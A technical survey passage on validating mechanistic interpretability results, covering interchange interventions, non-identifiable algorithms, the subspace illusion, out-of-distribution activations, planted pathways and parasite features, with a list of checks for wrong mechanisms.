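Swaps between month questions could not distinguish the two hypotheses, because under both, activations from a question whose answer is February should change the answer to February. Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped activations from month questions into ordinary sums. If the layer held only a position in the year, month questions with sums of 9 and 21 would have had the same effect, since both lead to September. Instead, the model gave different numbers. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting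 answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. For some month questions, such as one about twenty months after October, the model had given the wrong month. In 63% of swaps from such questions, it still gave the correct sum.

Swaps in the other direction, from sums into questions about months, weekdays or hours, gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. These experiments are strong evidence that the network does not add on a circle of twelve, though ordinary addition does not explain all of its answers.

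Researchers at Redwood Research developed a related method, causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. Under the a + b hypothesis, the location's value on (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with its value on (0, 3, 8), and the answer should stay at 6. Under the b + c hypothesis, it should be interchangeable with its value on (7, 4, 1). If the location holds a + b, the second replacement changes the answer to 14, and the b + c hypothesis fails. The method also replaces everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs, so a hypothesis that omits something important is likely to fail too. Geiger and colleagues treat causal scrubbing as a form of ablation within the theory of causal abstraction.

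### When more than one algorithm passes

Better test pairs cannot always single out one algorithm. In another network, three neurons hold a, b and c until the last layer adds them, so the network never computes a + b or b + c as a separate step. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 still replaces the base's a + b with the source's, and swapping along (0, 1, 1)/√2 does the same for b + c. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the first swap changes the neurons to (4, 5, 3) and the answer to 12. The second changes them to (1, 5.5, 6.5) and the answer to 13. Because the last layer uses only the total, the hypothesis that the network computes a + b and the hypothesis that it computes b + c both score 100% on every possible pair.

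Méloux and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in trained networks. In the small XOR network, they ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose value followed correctly from the neurons feeding into it.

In their second search, Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms. XOR can be written as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), or as (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x), among other formulas. They listed 56 formulas that a network of that depth could implement, and tested two. For each of the two, they looked for groups of neurons that matched the formula's intermediate gates with an IIA of 100%.

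| What they counted | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 (about 536 per circuit) |
| Perfect matches between the network and either of the two formulas | 159 |

The first two numbers are weaker evidence than the third. A circuit that works on its own is sufficient for XOR, but the full network may not depend on it. The 159 matches come from interventions on the full network.

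Larger networks were more ambiguous. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are too low, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

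Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from giving a network more neurons than its task needs. Language models have far more to do than compute XOR, but also far more neurons, so it is hard to extrapolate these results to them. Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network contains at least 3,209.

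Neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation should be rejected in favour of an entirely different one because it has one more node. Another weakness of simplicity as evidence is that training rewards a network for correct answers, whether or not it reaches them by the shortest route. The network may therefore not rely on the smallest circuit that computes XOR, even if that circuit is the easiest to understand.

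### A map that can fit any algorithm

In the network with three neurons, both hypotheses were at least sensible ways to add numbers. Sutter and colleagues prove a much stronger result: if researchers may use any reversible alignment map, then any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs. This is true of text, because one could list every finite string.
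- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer can result from some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time:

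1. Since no two inputs share the same activations, the activations identify the input. In principle, one can therefore work out from them the value of every variable in the algorithm.
2. The map gives each set of activations a code in which every single coordinate is enough to identify it. Such codes exist because there are only countably many sets of activations to label but uncountably many real numbers to use as labels.
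3. A swap combines coordinates from two codes. The swapped coordinate reveals the variable's value on the source, and the remaining coordinates reveal the base input. Together they determine what the algorithm would answer.
4. The inverse map sends each new combination to activations that the network turns into that answer. There are enough such activations for every combination to have its own.

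The map therefore carries out the algorithm's steps, while the network only has to retain enough information to identify its input and convert the final activations into an answer. The same construction would succeed for an absurd algorithm that first stores a − 7b and later adds 8b and c.

The earlier network with two neurons shows why the second assumption is essential. It stores a + b and c but not a or b alone, so the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce identical activations. With the source (4, 5, 7), the b + c hypothesis predicts 13 for the first base and 14 for the second. But a swap must give the same result for both, because it starts from the same activations. At least one prediction will be wrong whatever map the researcher uses, so the experiment refutes the hypothesis. Interchange interventions can therefore still rule out algorithms that need information the network discards.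 However, large networks may seldom discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding.

### Perfect scores for untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from linear maps to reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

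Their first task used four objects. The network had to decide whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether those two answers agreed. With linear maps, the match with an algorithm that computes both equalities was much worse in the third layer than in the first. This difference would normally suggest where in the network the algorithm's variables are, but with non-linear maps the match was almost perfect in all three layers.

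Sutter and colleagues then applied the most complex maps to an untrained network with random weights. In the best of five runs, its IIA was above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two possible answers. One algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, even in the trained network. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the network seems to retain the information. A map that researchers can train in practice will therefore not fit every algorithm.

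The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used the names task and an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the repeated name was the first or the second. They tested four sizes of Pythia model, and only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But a non-linear map could align the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. A perfect score on this test therefore does not show that a network carries out the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

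### Linear maps make an assumption too

Most researchers use linear maps, like the one in distributed alignment search. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps gave more believable results. Their IIA started low and rose during training along with the model's own accuracy. Allowing only linear maps would still not make the test fully reliable, because they can produce both false positives and false negatives.

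A test that allows only linear maps can reject a correct algorithm. Suppose the activations of two neurons give the coordinates of a point, and the network stores one variable as the point's angle around the origin and another as its distance from the origin. No linear swap can exchange the angle and leave the distance unchanged, although a simple non-linear map can. If a linear search fails, the algorithm may be wrong or the network may store its variables non-linearly. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that networks store information along straight directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis.

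Linear methods have often worked well, but Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which recurrent networks stored sequences non-linearly. The circles that represent days and months are a less clear exception, because a linear map can still pick out the plane that contains each circle.

Tests that use linear maps can also be too permissive. In the network with three neurons, linear directions fitted both algorithms perfectly. In some of the Pythia experiments, a linear map's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map itself had learned part of the task.

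Researchers had the same dispute about probes, because a complex probe may learn to compute a property instead of finding it in the activations. They proposed various ways to penalise complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved. They advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. They say they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

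### Limits on the map

Testing a map on new inputs can expose an artificial match. The theorem allows a map to treat every input as a special case, and such a map would not cover inputs it was not built for. In the names task, when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low, so the perfect scores had depended on the particular names. Such tests make the claim refutable again if the new inputs differ enough from the old ones. The other maps that Sutter and colleagues trained did work on new sentences that used familiar names. But passing the test doesn't identify the algorithm, because the two directions in the network with three neurons work for every set of numbers, including untried ones.

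A theory of the subject matter could also limit the map. The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that linguistics can supply explicit limits that experiments could contradict, with case studies on speech sounds and word structure. For example, phonologists say that b differs from p, and d from t, in voicing. A researcher could require a map for voicing that was trained on b and p to work on d and t without further training. This gives a reason, fixed in advance, to reject maps that fit only one pair. However, a network may not divide language up as linguists do. If no map meets the requirement, the theory may describe the network poorly, even if the network represents some of the sounds' properties.

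Zaghw and colleagues prove that once researchers have linked blocks of coordinates to concepts, only maps that keep the blocks separate are guaranteed to preserve what an intervention means. On this view, the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof cause trouble because they spread information about the whole input over every coordinate, not because they are non-linear.

This restores a fixed meaning for interventions. In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between separately trained autoencoders, and the interventions still had roughly their intended effects. But someone has to find the right blocks first, and the methods that provably recover them rely on conditions that nobody has established for the activations of a large language model. In the network with three neurons, a direction for b + c mixes two blocks if a, b and c are known to be separate blocks,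 but if the blocks are unknown, the theorem gives no basis for choosing between the directions.

### Tests that leave the algorithm unstated

Another problem is that the researcher has to think of the right algorithm before testing it. But IIA uses nothing from the algorithm except its predicted answer after a swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) therefore requires the researcher to specify only the possible answers for each value of a variable and a rule for how the answer should change.

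In one example, a multiple-choice question asks for the colour of coconuts and labels its options X, C, P and A. The second option is correct, while the source is a different question whose fourth option is correct. Under the rule, the first question should take on the source's position, so after the swap the model should answer A, the fourth label. The researcher doesn't need to explain how the model finds the correct option, or even know which option is correct, because the target comes from the model's own probabilities on the source. The method then learns a small set of directions by gradient descent, as distributed alignment search does.

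The table compares the two methods at the best layer on tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The scores are IIA percentages.

| Variable and model | Random directions | Distributed alignment search | Muratore and Mathis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, colour questions, Gemma 2 2B | 33 | 93 | 92 |
| Position of the correct option, colour questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 91 | 91 |
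| Position of the correct option, science questions, Gemma 2 2B | 33 | 88 | 89 |
| Position of the correct option, science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 84 | 92 |
| Carried digit in addition, Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 35 | 46 |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 65 | 64 |

The new method had more data and training in these comparisons. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same amount of data and training, the methods did about equally well. The new method did worse on another task, which involves looking up facts such as a city's continent.

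Using the model's own answers as targets helps most when the model is wrong. In 111 test pairs, Gemma had answered the source science question incorrectly. Directions trained on the model's own probabilities transferred its wrong answer in 85.9% of these pairs, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the correct answers. The model's own probabilities are therefore better targets for explaining what it does, since correct answers describe the task rather than the model's state.

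Muratore and Mathis had trained on questions with capital letters as labels, so they also tested whether the directions depended on the labels. Swapping the position from a question labelled with digits into one labelled with capital letters gave the predicted answer at least 92% of the time. Swaps from capital letters to digits did so less than half the time, although the model answered 95% of the questions with digits correctly. The directions therefore hold the position in a form that carries over between labels, but the model must partly use something else when the labels are digits.

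This approach lets researchers look for a variable without first guessing the whole algorithm, but it also supports a smaller claim. Knowing where a model represents the position of the correct option does not explain how the model works out that position. The approach also does not guarantee that there is only one answer. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps, partly because of Sutter and colleagues' results. They acknowledge that other directions might pass the same test and that a swap can work through a pathway unrelated to the variable.

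Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without proposing what it is. They regard alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model implements it. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. If the two models share an algorithm, the activations of one model's variants should be no closer to that model's activations than to the other model's. The score is near 1 when this holds and near 0 when the two models are easy to tell apart.

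The method was tested on six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count the numbers. Each program was converted into 100 different transformers. Pairs of transformers built from the same program scored high. Pairs built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs built from one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. For the names task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

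If a small model and a large one pass this test, a researcher has some reason to apply an explanation of the small one to the large one, though two models can share an algorithm that nobody has identified. The method measures similarity with linear transformations, so it also relies on an assumption about how networks store information. For language models, it requires a circuit that someone has already found.

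### Whether several descriptions can be true

Searching for a single algorithm may be a mistake. Méloux and colleagues point out that philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one phenomenon when the explanations serve different purposes or describe it at different levels. "The network adds three numbers" and "the network stores a + b in layer 2" can both be true. Rival accounts at the same level can also coexist. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

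On this view, an explanation that passed its tests is still useful even if rival explanations have not been ruled out. Researchers should still look for a decisive experiment, because if two explanations predict different answers after the same change to the same activations, at least one is wrong. Differences in purpose or level also cannot account for the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately compared explanations that shared both.

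The two descriptions of the three-neuron network never conflict in this way. Both correctly predict the effect of every change to the neurons, so someone who wants to control the network's answer can use either. But neither gives any reason to say that the network adds those two numbers first.

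## Checking that an intervention works through the model's own mechanism

A swap combines activations from two inputs, which may put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces. The network will still compute an answer from that state, but it may use parts that do nothing on ordinary inputs. If those parts produce the predicted answer, the experiment seems to confirm an explanation of how the network normally works, when it has only shown how the network behaves during the swap. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control the answer, but it undermines any claim that the network uses the variable when it processes ordinary text.

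### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen when researchers swap activations along a single direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is always 0, but if it were nonzero, later layers would add six times its value to the logit difference (the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is"). The network computes the subject's number by another path, which produces a logit difference of 3 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones.

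The base is a singular sentence, with activations (−1, 0), and the source is a plural one, with activations (1, 0).

| What the researcher swaps | New activations | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −3 |
| The first neuron | (1, 0) | −3 |
| The second neuron | (−1, 0) | −3 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | −3 |
| The position along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 3 |

Only the last swap changes the answer. The two sentences differ along the diagonal because of the first neuron, but moving along the diagonal also changes the second neuron, which affects the output. Swapping the other way gives (0, −1) and turns 3 into −3, while a swap between two plural sentences changes nothing. So the hypothesis that this direction stores the subject's number has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even though neither neuron contributes to the answer in an ordinary run. Distributed alignment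 search could easily find this direction, because its loss depends only on whether the network gives the answers the hypothesis predicts.

Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. They expect such pairs to be common in MLP layers. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but its output weights map their values to only 768 numbers. The null space of those weights, which is the set of directions that have no effect on the layer's output, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions.

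Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the names task in GPT-2 small. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads in later layers use this information. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, and earlier research had found that it contributed little. They searched for a direction in this MLP that carried the names' position, and for another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how far each swap lowered the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. A fall of more than 100% means that the repeated name has the higher logit on average.

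| What they swapped | Fall in the logit difference | Swaps after which the model gave the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

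Removing the part that later weights ignore eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, as one would expect of an illusion, but left most of the residual stream direction's effect intact. Swapping the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, so the layer probably doesn't normally carry the names' position to the name movers.

Makelov and colleagues also show that a swap along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights. An edit could therefore change the fact a model recalls by activating a dormant path in a layer that doesn't store that fact. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that patching results did not reliably predict where edits work.

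### The reply from the developers of the method

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Their first objection concerns a small network that Makelov and colleagues used as an example. For an input x, its three neurons hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron as the real carrier of x and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as illusory.

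Wu and colleagues applied the null-space test to the third neuron. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they used what remained to replace an input of 1 with an input of 5, the output rose only to 1.8, or 20% of the full effect. The test would therefore reject the one direction that everyone considers genuine.

The 20% depends on scale, however. Makelov and colleagues' formula for a swap requires a direction of length 1. If we stretch (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5, the full effect. The illusory direction also keeps its full effect after stretching, because removing its null-space part leaves a vector along the same line as (0, 0.4, 0.2). Without stretching, it keeps 40%, twice as much as the genuine direction. The test cannot separate the two directions in this network on either scale, so Wu and colleagues' conclusion about the example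 holds, though not for the reason they give.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between illusory and genuine directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the coordinates of its three neurons makes the illusory direction the genuine one. They argue that this reasoning does not apply to a real model, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

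Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a genuine representation will often lie partly in the null space of the later weights. Activations vary with the input in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and there is no reason to expect those directions to be orthogonal to the null space.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The model solves the names task 91.6% of the time, so they regard an accuracy of 4.2% for the swap as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with effects of this size would together change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction reached an accuracy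 of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

Both groups therefore agree that the MLP does not hold the names' position, and they mainly dispute whether a partial effect there is a problem. This case is easy to dismiss because accuracy in GPT-2 is low, but high accuracy would not have resolved the dispute, since the swap in the two-neuron example works every time.

### Activations outside the natural range

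The dormant neuron in that example takes a value it never has on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured how far common interventions move activations away from natural ones. They tested three methods:

- mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs
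- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them
- a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many directions to swap.

For each method, they compared the edited activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other set. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. They also measured the straight-line distance between each edited activation and its original, and plotted both groups along the two directions in which they varied most.

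Swapping coordinates between activations almost always produces some points outside the region that the model's own activations occupy. Suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of the top point, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinates being swapped.

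An unnatural activation can be harmless. If it differs from natural ones only in directions that don't affect later layers, those layers will compute what they would have from a natural one. The same is true if later layers use only the sign of a value, and the swap produces a value of unusual size with the usual sign. Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim being tested. A departure that cancels out in a layer's total output doesn't affect a claim about that output, but it could affect a claim about how much each neuron contributes.

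Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which mean-difference patching is misleading. The network assigns an input to class A if the activations of three neurons sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. They add the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinary A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
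| Second ordinary A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either ordinary B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits change the class as predicted. The first works only through neuron 3, which is never active on ordinary inputs, so its success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. The second works through neuron 1, which also produces class A on an ordinary input.

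An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can produce a third class, C. A signal of 0.9 is too weak to do this on an ordinary input, but it is strong enough when combined with the activity in neuron 3, so the same edit then produces class C instead of A. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts, though nobody can test every context.

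To keep edited activations closer to natural ones, they add a penalty to the loss that distributed alignment search minimises. For each swap, they find natural activations with the variable values that the swap is supposed to produce, and average them to get a target t. If h* is the edited activation, the penalty is

½‖h* − t‖² − ½ cos(h*, t),

where the first term grows with the distance from the target and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In an experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the departure from natural activations without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

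On synthetic data, training with a version of the penalty that applied only to the directions being swapped, instead of the usual loss, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of the search.

The penalty discourages both harmless and misleading departures, and Grant and colleagues say they have no general way to tell the two apart. The software library *reward-lens* flags patches that end up far from natural activations, then labels them harmless if they have little effect on the output and pernicious if they have a large one. But a patch that works through the model's own mechanism should also have a large effect, so the size of the effect is a poor way to recognise a wrong mechanism.

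### Planting pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason, so nobody can measure how well a test detects them. In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king".

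Each planted unit adds up its inputs in a fixed way and activates only if the total exceeds its highest value on the benchmark's prompts. The model's decisions on those prompts therefore stay the same, but an intervention that pushes activations beyond their usual range can activate the unit. Some units acted on the output directly, while others sent their signal through one or 64 of the model's existing neurons. In the hardest version, the signal passed through 128 existing neurons, and Liu and Chen limited each one to values it takes on ordinary prompts, so that only the combination of values was unusual.

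Researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions and could check any of them by switching off the planted pathways. If an intervention produced the predicted answer but switching off the pathways flipped that answer, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

The obvious warning sign is an edited activation that lies far from natural ones, but this did not work. Liu and Chen's own test looks at later layers instead:

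1. For every MLP neuron after the edited layer, record its range of values at the final position in ordinary runs that end in the same answer.
2. Repeat the intervention, but clamp each of these neurons to its range.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the answer disappears, and divide by the typical logit difference on ordinary prompts.

If clamping lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1 and the typical value is 3, the score is 1. In Grant and colleagues' small network, neuron 3 is always 0 on ordinary A inputs, so clamping would hold it at 0. The first edit would then fail, but the second would still work.

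A variant of the test first moves each later layer's activations towards combinations of values that occur in similar ordinary runs. The table gives AUROCs for how well three measures separated interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism from those that succeeded through the model's own. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and each range covers all four models and both tasks.

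| Measure | Pathways that push neurons outside their range | Pathways that keep every neuron within its range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Correcting combinations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Many of the distance figures are well below 0.5, so the interventions that succeeded for the wrong reason were often closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to flip the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

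The good results for clamping are weaker evidence than they seem, because clamping is designed to catch neurons outside their usual range and most of the planted pathways push neurons outside that range. The pathways that stay within range are a better test of whether clamping would work on an unknown mechanism. Correcting combinations usually helped with these pathways, but on the pronoun task in Qwen no measure was reliably better than guessing.

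### Searches that prefer the shortcut

Liu and Chen also ran distributed alignment search on the altered models. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their range, 81 to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on those pathways. On subject-verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share was below 8% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen. The search uses gradient descent, which finds whichever pathway most easily produces the target answers, and the model may never use that pathway itself.

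In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of successful swaps that relied on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5% on the pronoun task. The search's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not solve the problem when the search could not use the directions that carried the genuine signal. Fewer swaps then succeeded, but at least 92% of those that did still relied on the planted pathways.

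The results were more reassuring in the original models, which had no planted pathways. Across patching, mean-difference patching and distributed alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on out-of-range activity, meaning they scored above 1 on the clamping test. The exception was a restricted search in Qwen. Liu and Chen barred this search from using the direction that the ordinary search had found and either one or four of the directions in which activations varied most. On subject-verb agreement, about 30% of its successes scored above 1 (49 of 154 with one high-variance direction barred, and 47 of 155 with four).

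The restriction seems to matter more than the choice of model, because ordinary distributed alignment search at the same place in Qwen produced only 2 such cases in 808 successes. But restricting the search does not always lead to unnatural routes. With one main direction barred in Pythia-6.9B, the search succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The genuine signal in that model probably extends beyond the removed directions.

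The Qwen cases are only candidates for wrong mechanisms, because later layers may react to the clamping itself, as in self-repair, and distort the score. The low figures elsewhere are also limited evidence against wrong mechanisms. In the altered models, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through a wrong mechanism when neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. Liu and Chen examined only MLP neurons at the final position, so they would also have missed a route through attention heads.

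### Parasite features

An intervention can mislead even if it keeps activations within the range that ordinary inputs produce. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment in which a neuron is added to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so adding it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Yet a researcher could combine the neuron's direction with the direction that controls the number of the verb. Swapping activations along the combined direction would make it seem that the model uses "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter".

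Real models don't need an added neuron for this, because they already have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects. Sutter and colleagues define the two ingredients as follows:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by a feature. Every input with the feature lies above some threshold along the direction, and every input without it lies below the negative of that threshold.
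- A steering direction controls an output. Above a certain threshold, the model gives one kind of output, and below the negative of that threshold it gives the other.

A parasite feature combines two directions that are causally unrelated in the model but together look like a variable of the proposed algorithm.

Suppose masculine subjects lie at −1 and feminine subjects at 1 along the gender direction. All the sentences have singular subjects and lie at −2 along the number direction, and the model uses a plural verb when the number coordinate is above 1. A swap along a single direction between the gender and number directions can move the number coordinate by at most half the difference in gender, from −2 to −1, so the verb stays singular. But a linear map that also stretches the coordinates can add twice the difference in gender to the number coordinate, moving it from −2 to 2, and the model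 will then prefer "are".

Sutter and colleagues prove that a reversible linear map of this kind exists whenever the inputs form tight enough groups. The groups must be tight because the stretching also magnifies small differences between sentences of the same gender, which could otherwise push a sentence across a threshold. Sutter and colleagues also prove a similar result, under stricter conditions, for maps that only rotate the activations, as the usual form of distributed alignment search does. In 2025, Sutter and three of these colleagues had shown that unrestricted non-linear maps can fit any algorithm. The new result extends the worry to much simpler maps.

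They then looked for parasite features in trained models, using maps that rotate the activations and stretch only two of the resulting coordinates. In pythia-1b, such maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, they tested a more plausible variable, the carried digit in two-digit addition. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Maps that included the stretching were much more successful at producing such changes than rotations alone.

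To see how the maps worked, Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to many points in the plane of the two stretched coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In both tasks, the prompts formed two groups along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. Both groups lay in the area where the output stayed the same. When they repeated this with ordinary number agreement, singular and plural sentences lay in the areas that produced the matching verb forms.

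They also removed the two coordinates from Llama. Its accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. Llama's addition therefore seems to depend very little on these coordinates, though self-repair could hide a larger role.

The gender result is easy to interpret because English verbs don't depend on the subject's gender. The addition result is harder to judge because the carry does affect the tens digit. Sutter and colleagues offer no exact test of whether two directions are causally unrelated, so their evidence is the layout of the plane and the small effect of removing it. They could also make the same information about the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the map supplies the connection. Llama might still compute a carry and represent it elsewhere or non-linearly.

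Sutter and colleagues regard Makelov and colleagues' illusion as a special case of a parasite feature. In that illusion, one direction is in the null space, so it doesn't affect later layers, and the other is inactive on ordinary inputs. A parasite feature can use two directions that are both active and useful. For example, the model may use one direction for gender, to choose between "he" and "she", and normally use the other, the steering direction, for the number of verbs. Removing the null-space part would then leave the effect intact, and the edited activation might look like one from an ordinary plural sentence.

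### Which checks to run

A researcher whose swap gives the predicted answers can look for a wrong mechanism with the following checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **See whether the model follows the proposed rule on unedited inputs.** It doesn't follow the gender rule, because it predicts "is" after "The woman next to the counter". This check can't expose a false account of a task that the model performs correctly, such as addition.
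2. **Swap the whole component.** If this has no effect but a swap along one direction does, as in GPT-2's MLP, the direction is suspect. A component could still contain two genuine signals that normally cancel out. In the residual stream, a whole swap replaces nearly everything the model knows at that position, so it will usually work whether or not the direction is genuine.
3. **Remove the null-space part of the direction.** A large loss of effect suggests a dormant path, though genuine directions can also lie partly in the null space. Parasite features can pass this check.
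4. **Map where ordinary inputs lie.** If inputs with different values of the variable all lie in the area that produces the same output, the map may have linked unrelated directions. This is practical only when the map uses one or two coordinates, because nobody can search a large space point by point.
5. **Ablate the direction on ordinary inputs.** If performance hardly changes, the model may not use it. But a backup component could also have taken over.
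6. **Clamp later neurons to their usual ranges.** If the predicted answer disappears, the swap probably relied on unusual activity. Clamping often misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, and would probably also miss a parasite feature that moves one sentence's activations to where another kind of sentence normally lies.

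## Checking results against chance and on new inputs

An intervention that works through the model's own mechanism can still mislead. The researcher may have tested so many components that a few were bound to show an effect by chance, or the effect may hold only for the kind of prompt used in the experiment.

### The dead salmon

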